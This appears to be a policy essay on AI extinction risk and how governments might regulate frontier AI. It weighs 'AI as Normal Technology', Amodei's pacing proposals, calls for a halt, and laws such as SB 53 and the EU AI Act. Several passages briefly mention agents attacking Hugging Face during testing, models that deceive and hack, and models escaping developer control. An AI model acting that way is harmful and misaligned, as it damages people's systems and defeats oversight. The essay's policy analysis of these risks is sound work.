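"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to asteroid 2024 YR4, which either was or wasn't on course to hit the Earth, and contrasts both with a 10% forecast of nuclear war, which it says mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold. The asteroid comparison supports spending on research, but astronomers knew they had until December 2032 to finish measuring, whereas nobody knows when superintelligence would arrive.

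"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing before any harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep working. It favours early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a healthy free press. It opposes nonproliferation, its term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the paper argues that enforcement would need ever more intrusive surveillance. Relying on a few dominant models would also create single points of failure, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

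The fourth group of resilience measures in "AI as Normal Technology" fits poorly with the test the paper applies to nonproliferation, that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. The group includes open models and competition between developers, which the paper admits might make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper nevertheless recommends pursuing them "cautiously" and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published. The open release of the most capable models therefore fails the same test as nonproliferation.

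### The case for slowing or stopping

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could do catastrophic damage.

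He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to doing psychology on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian states. The first has a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

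Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop advanced AI development rather than slow it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding how they work, and so can't choose what a superintelligence would want. They also argue that there would be no second attempt, because nobody would survive a failure. They call for a treaty, backed by force, under which an international authority would monitor even small clusters of advanced chips. They suggest a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. They give little weight to the possibility that they are wrong, so they don't present the treaty as a robust policy.

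AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to Narayanan and Kapoor by predicting that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting models would overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this forecast. They also argue that even if AI advances very quickly, most of its benefits and risks come from putting it to use, which institutions do slowly.

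The July attack is a problem for this reply. No hospital or bank had adopted those agents, and they did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, so slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face. The gradual trials that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work only if the early ones are contained.

Their objections to restriction still count against Amodei's plan. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tight controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Export controls are one of their main examples of nonproliferation. Amodei also concedes that some agreements between companies on how fast to develop AI would be legally difficult without government support. Letting the leading companies set the pace together could protect the public or protect the companies from competition.

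Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. He also argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, since developers' choices change it and the right ones could make it very small. Their choices surely do change it, but how small they can make it depends on whether anyone can align a superintelligence at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this is possible without arguing for it. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about how difficult alignment is, two extra years of careful work would mostly postpone the disaster.

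A government unsure who is right could prepare for a halt in AI development without ordering one. It could find out where the largest computing clusters are, give a regulator the legal power to stop a training run, and discuss verification with other countries. These steps would cost far less than a halt if the danger proved imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry about the concentration of power, so the law would need to limit the regulator's power to narrowly defined circumstances and have a court supervise its use.

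### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce.

Early rules can be wasteful because they fix categories before anybody knows which ones matter. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk. Such a law would cover both a program that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms. Amodei once preferred to start with transparency, partly because overly prescriptive legislation might become "safety theater".

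Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this sequence is too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. California adopted SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a clear warning came two years before a catastrophe, a legislature that responded at California's pace would finish about a year too late.

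Passing a conditional law in advance removes most of that delay. The Kill Switch Act gives officials 90 days to write the rules, after which they could respond to a reported incident within days or weeks. The restriction would still take effect only after evidence appears, but the rules would already be written. The first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself, however, and a conditional limit can't replace slowing down beforehand in that case. Someone who thinks such a sudden disaster is likely has a good reason to prefer Amodei's plan or a halt.

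Governments can also try to get the evidence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge every AI policy partly by how much officials learn from it. Mandatory reporting does well on this measure, and so do the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, who would see a company's training methods as well as its finished models.

### How laws avoid the number

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires agreement on the probability of extinction. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, including help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's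 control. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks.

California's law sets a threshold of fifty deaths, about 166 million times fewer than extinction would cause. This low threshold lets a legislator who finds extinction absurd vote for the law, while someone who fears extinction can value its clause about models escaping control. But deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "material" still requires a judgement about likelihood. The law uses these words instead of a numerical probability, so each company has to decide what they mean for its own models, and a court can interpret them.

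The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, those whose reach or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, rights or society could have a significant impact across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the developer still has to assess probability for a particular model, but Parliament didn't have to settle it for AI as a whole.

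The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold, but crossing it would trigger a pause instead of the duty to assess and reduce risks that applies in Europe. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough sign of danger, and it will become less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept honest records, even when nobody can calculate the chance of extinction. However, an audit would have a limited effect on extinction risk if the promised tests were poor.

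By contrast, Britain's *National Risk Register* places each emergency on a grid of likelihood and impact. Officials sort the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, they assess likelihood over five years. The method works for floods, which have a long record, and helps officials compare emergencies that need funding from the same budget.

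AI extinction would be very hard to place on this grid. If Hubinger's 10% over a decade reflected a constant yearly risk, it would mean about 5.1% over five years, in the second-highest band. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about 0.02% over five years, in the lowest band. That band includes risks of both one in 1,000 and one in a billion. The top level of the impact scale starts at about 1,000 deaths, so extinction would get the same score as a disaster that killed just over 1,000 people. Britain has classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over a long period, and it keeps such risks off the grid.

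### Action up to December 2026

American federal policy on frontier AI (the most capable systems) still relies mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government review these models before release. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the text might weaken America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the review window shrank from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the final order. The Standard reports that the administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

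On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord encourages similar steps across the industry. An independent audit passes the robustness test more convincingly when the company can't cancel it at will.

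In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. He wants companies to assess risks before they train or internally use an advanced model, and the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. He also proposed embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

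Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". This is a fair test, and Congress could apply it by writing the bill Amodei describes.

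*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party has no settled plan, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

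Sanders intends to reintroduce his ban in January, but bills that already have Republican sponsors have better prospects with these numbers. Lieu hopes to pass one of them, the Kill Switch Act, before the new Congress meets. Another, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. Under a summary released on 19 November, stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

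CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. At a debate on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, argued for one consistent national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states must be able to respond to new risks. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A federal minimum that states can exceed seems more robust, because some protection remains if Congress has underestimated the danger. If the danger is small, the drawback is differing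 state rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones.

There has been less international action. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. This easily passes the robustness test because a hotline costs little and could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's support for chip controls gives Beijing some grounds for that suspicion, so his second and third steps may work against each other.

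### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Even a robust policy takes up political attention. Critics such as Lennard argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides this criticism into several claims, including that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and shifts legislators' focus to hypothetical future systems.

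The paper finds little support for these claims. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and would also explain why more people began to worry. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the charge predicts. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real, since money spent on removing bias from training data may not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper also relies on selected examples, so experiments are a better test.

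*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in the journal PNAS, reports three online survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

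Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much greater throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so a new fear displaces an old one.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. Months of heavy coverage might have a different effect, and the experiments could have missed a small effect. If two groups of 1,200 people each answer a yes-or-no question, for instance, the difference between them has a margin of error of about four percentage points. More importantly, the participants didn't have to schedule hearings or divide a budget. People can worry about many things at once, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the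 same morning on data centres.

The midterm elections offer a rough check on the effect of longer coverage. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The poll came two months after Coxon's warning, and data centres are one of the present harms that Lennard thought people would overlook. But nobody knows what voters would have said without the warning. A more direct test would be to count the hearings, bills and staff that Congress devotes to each kind of harm before and after September 2026.
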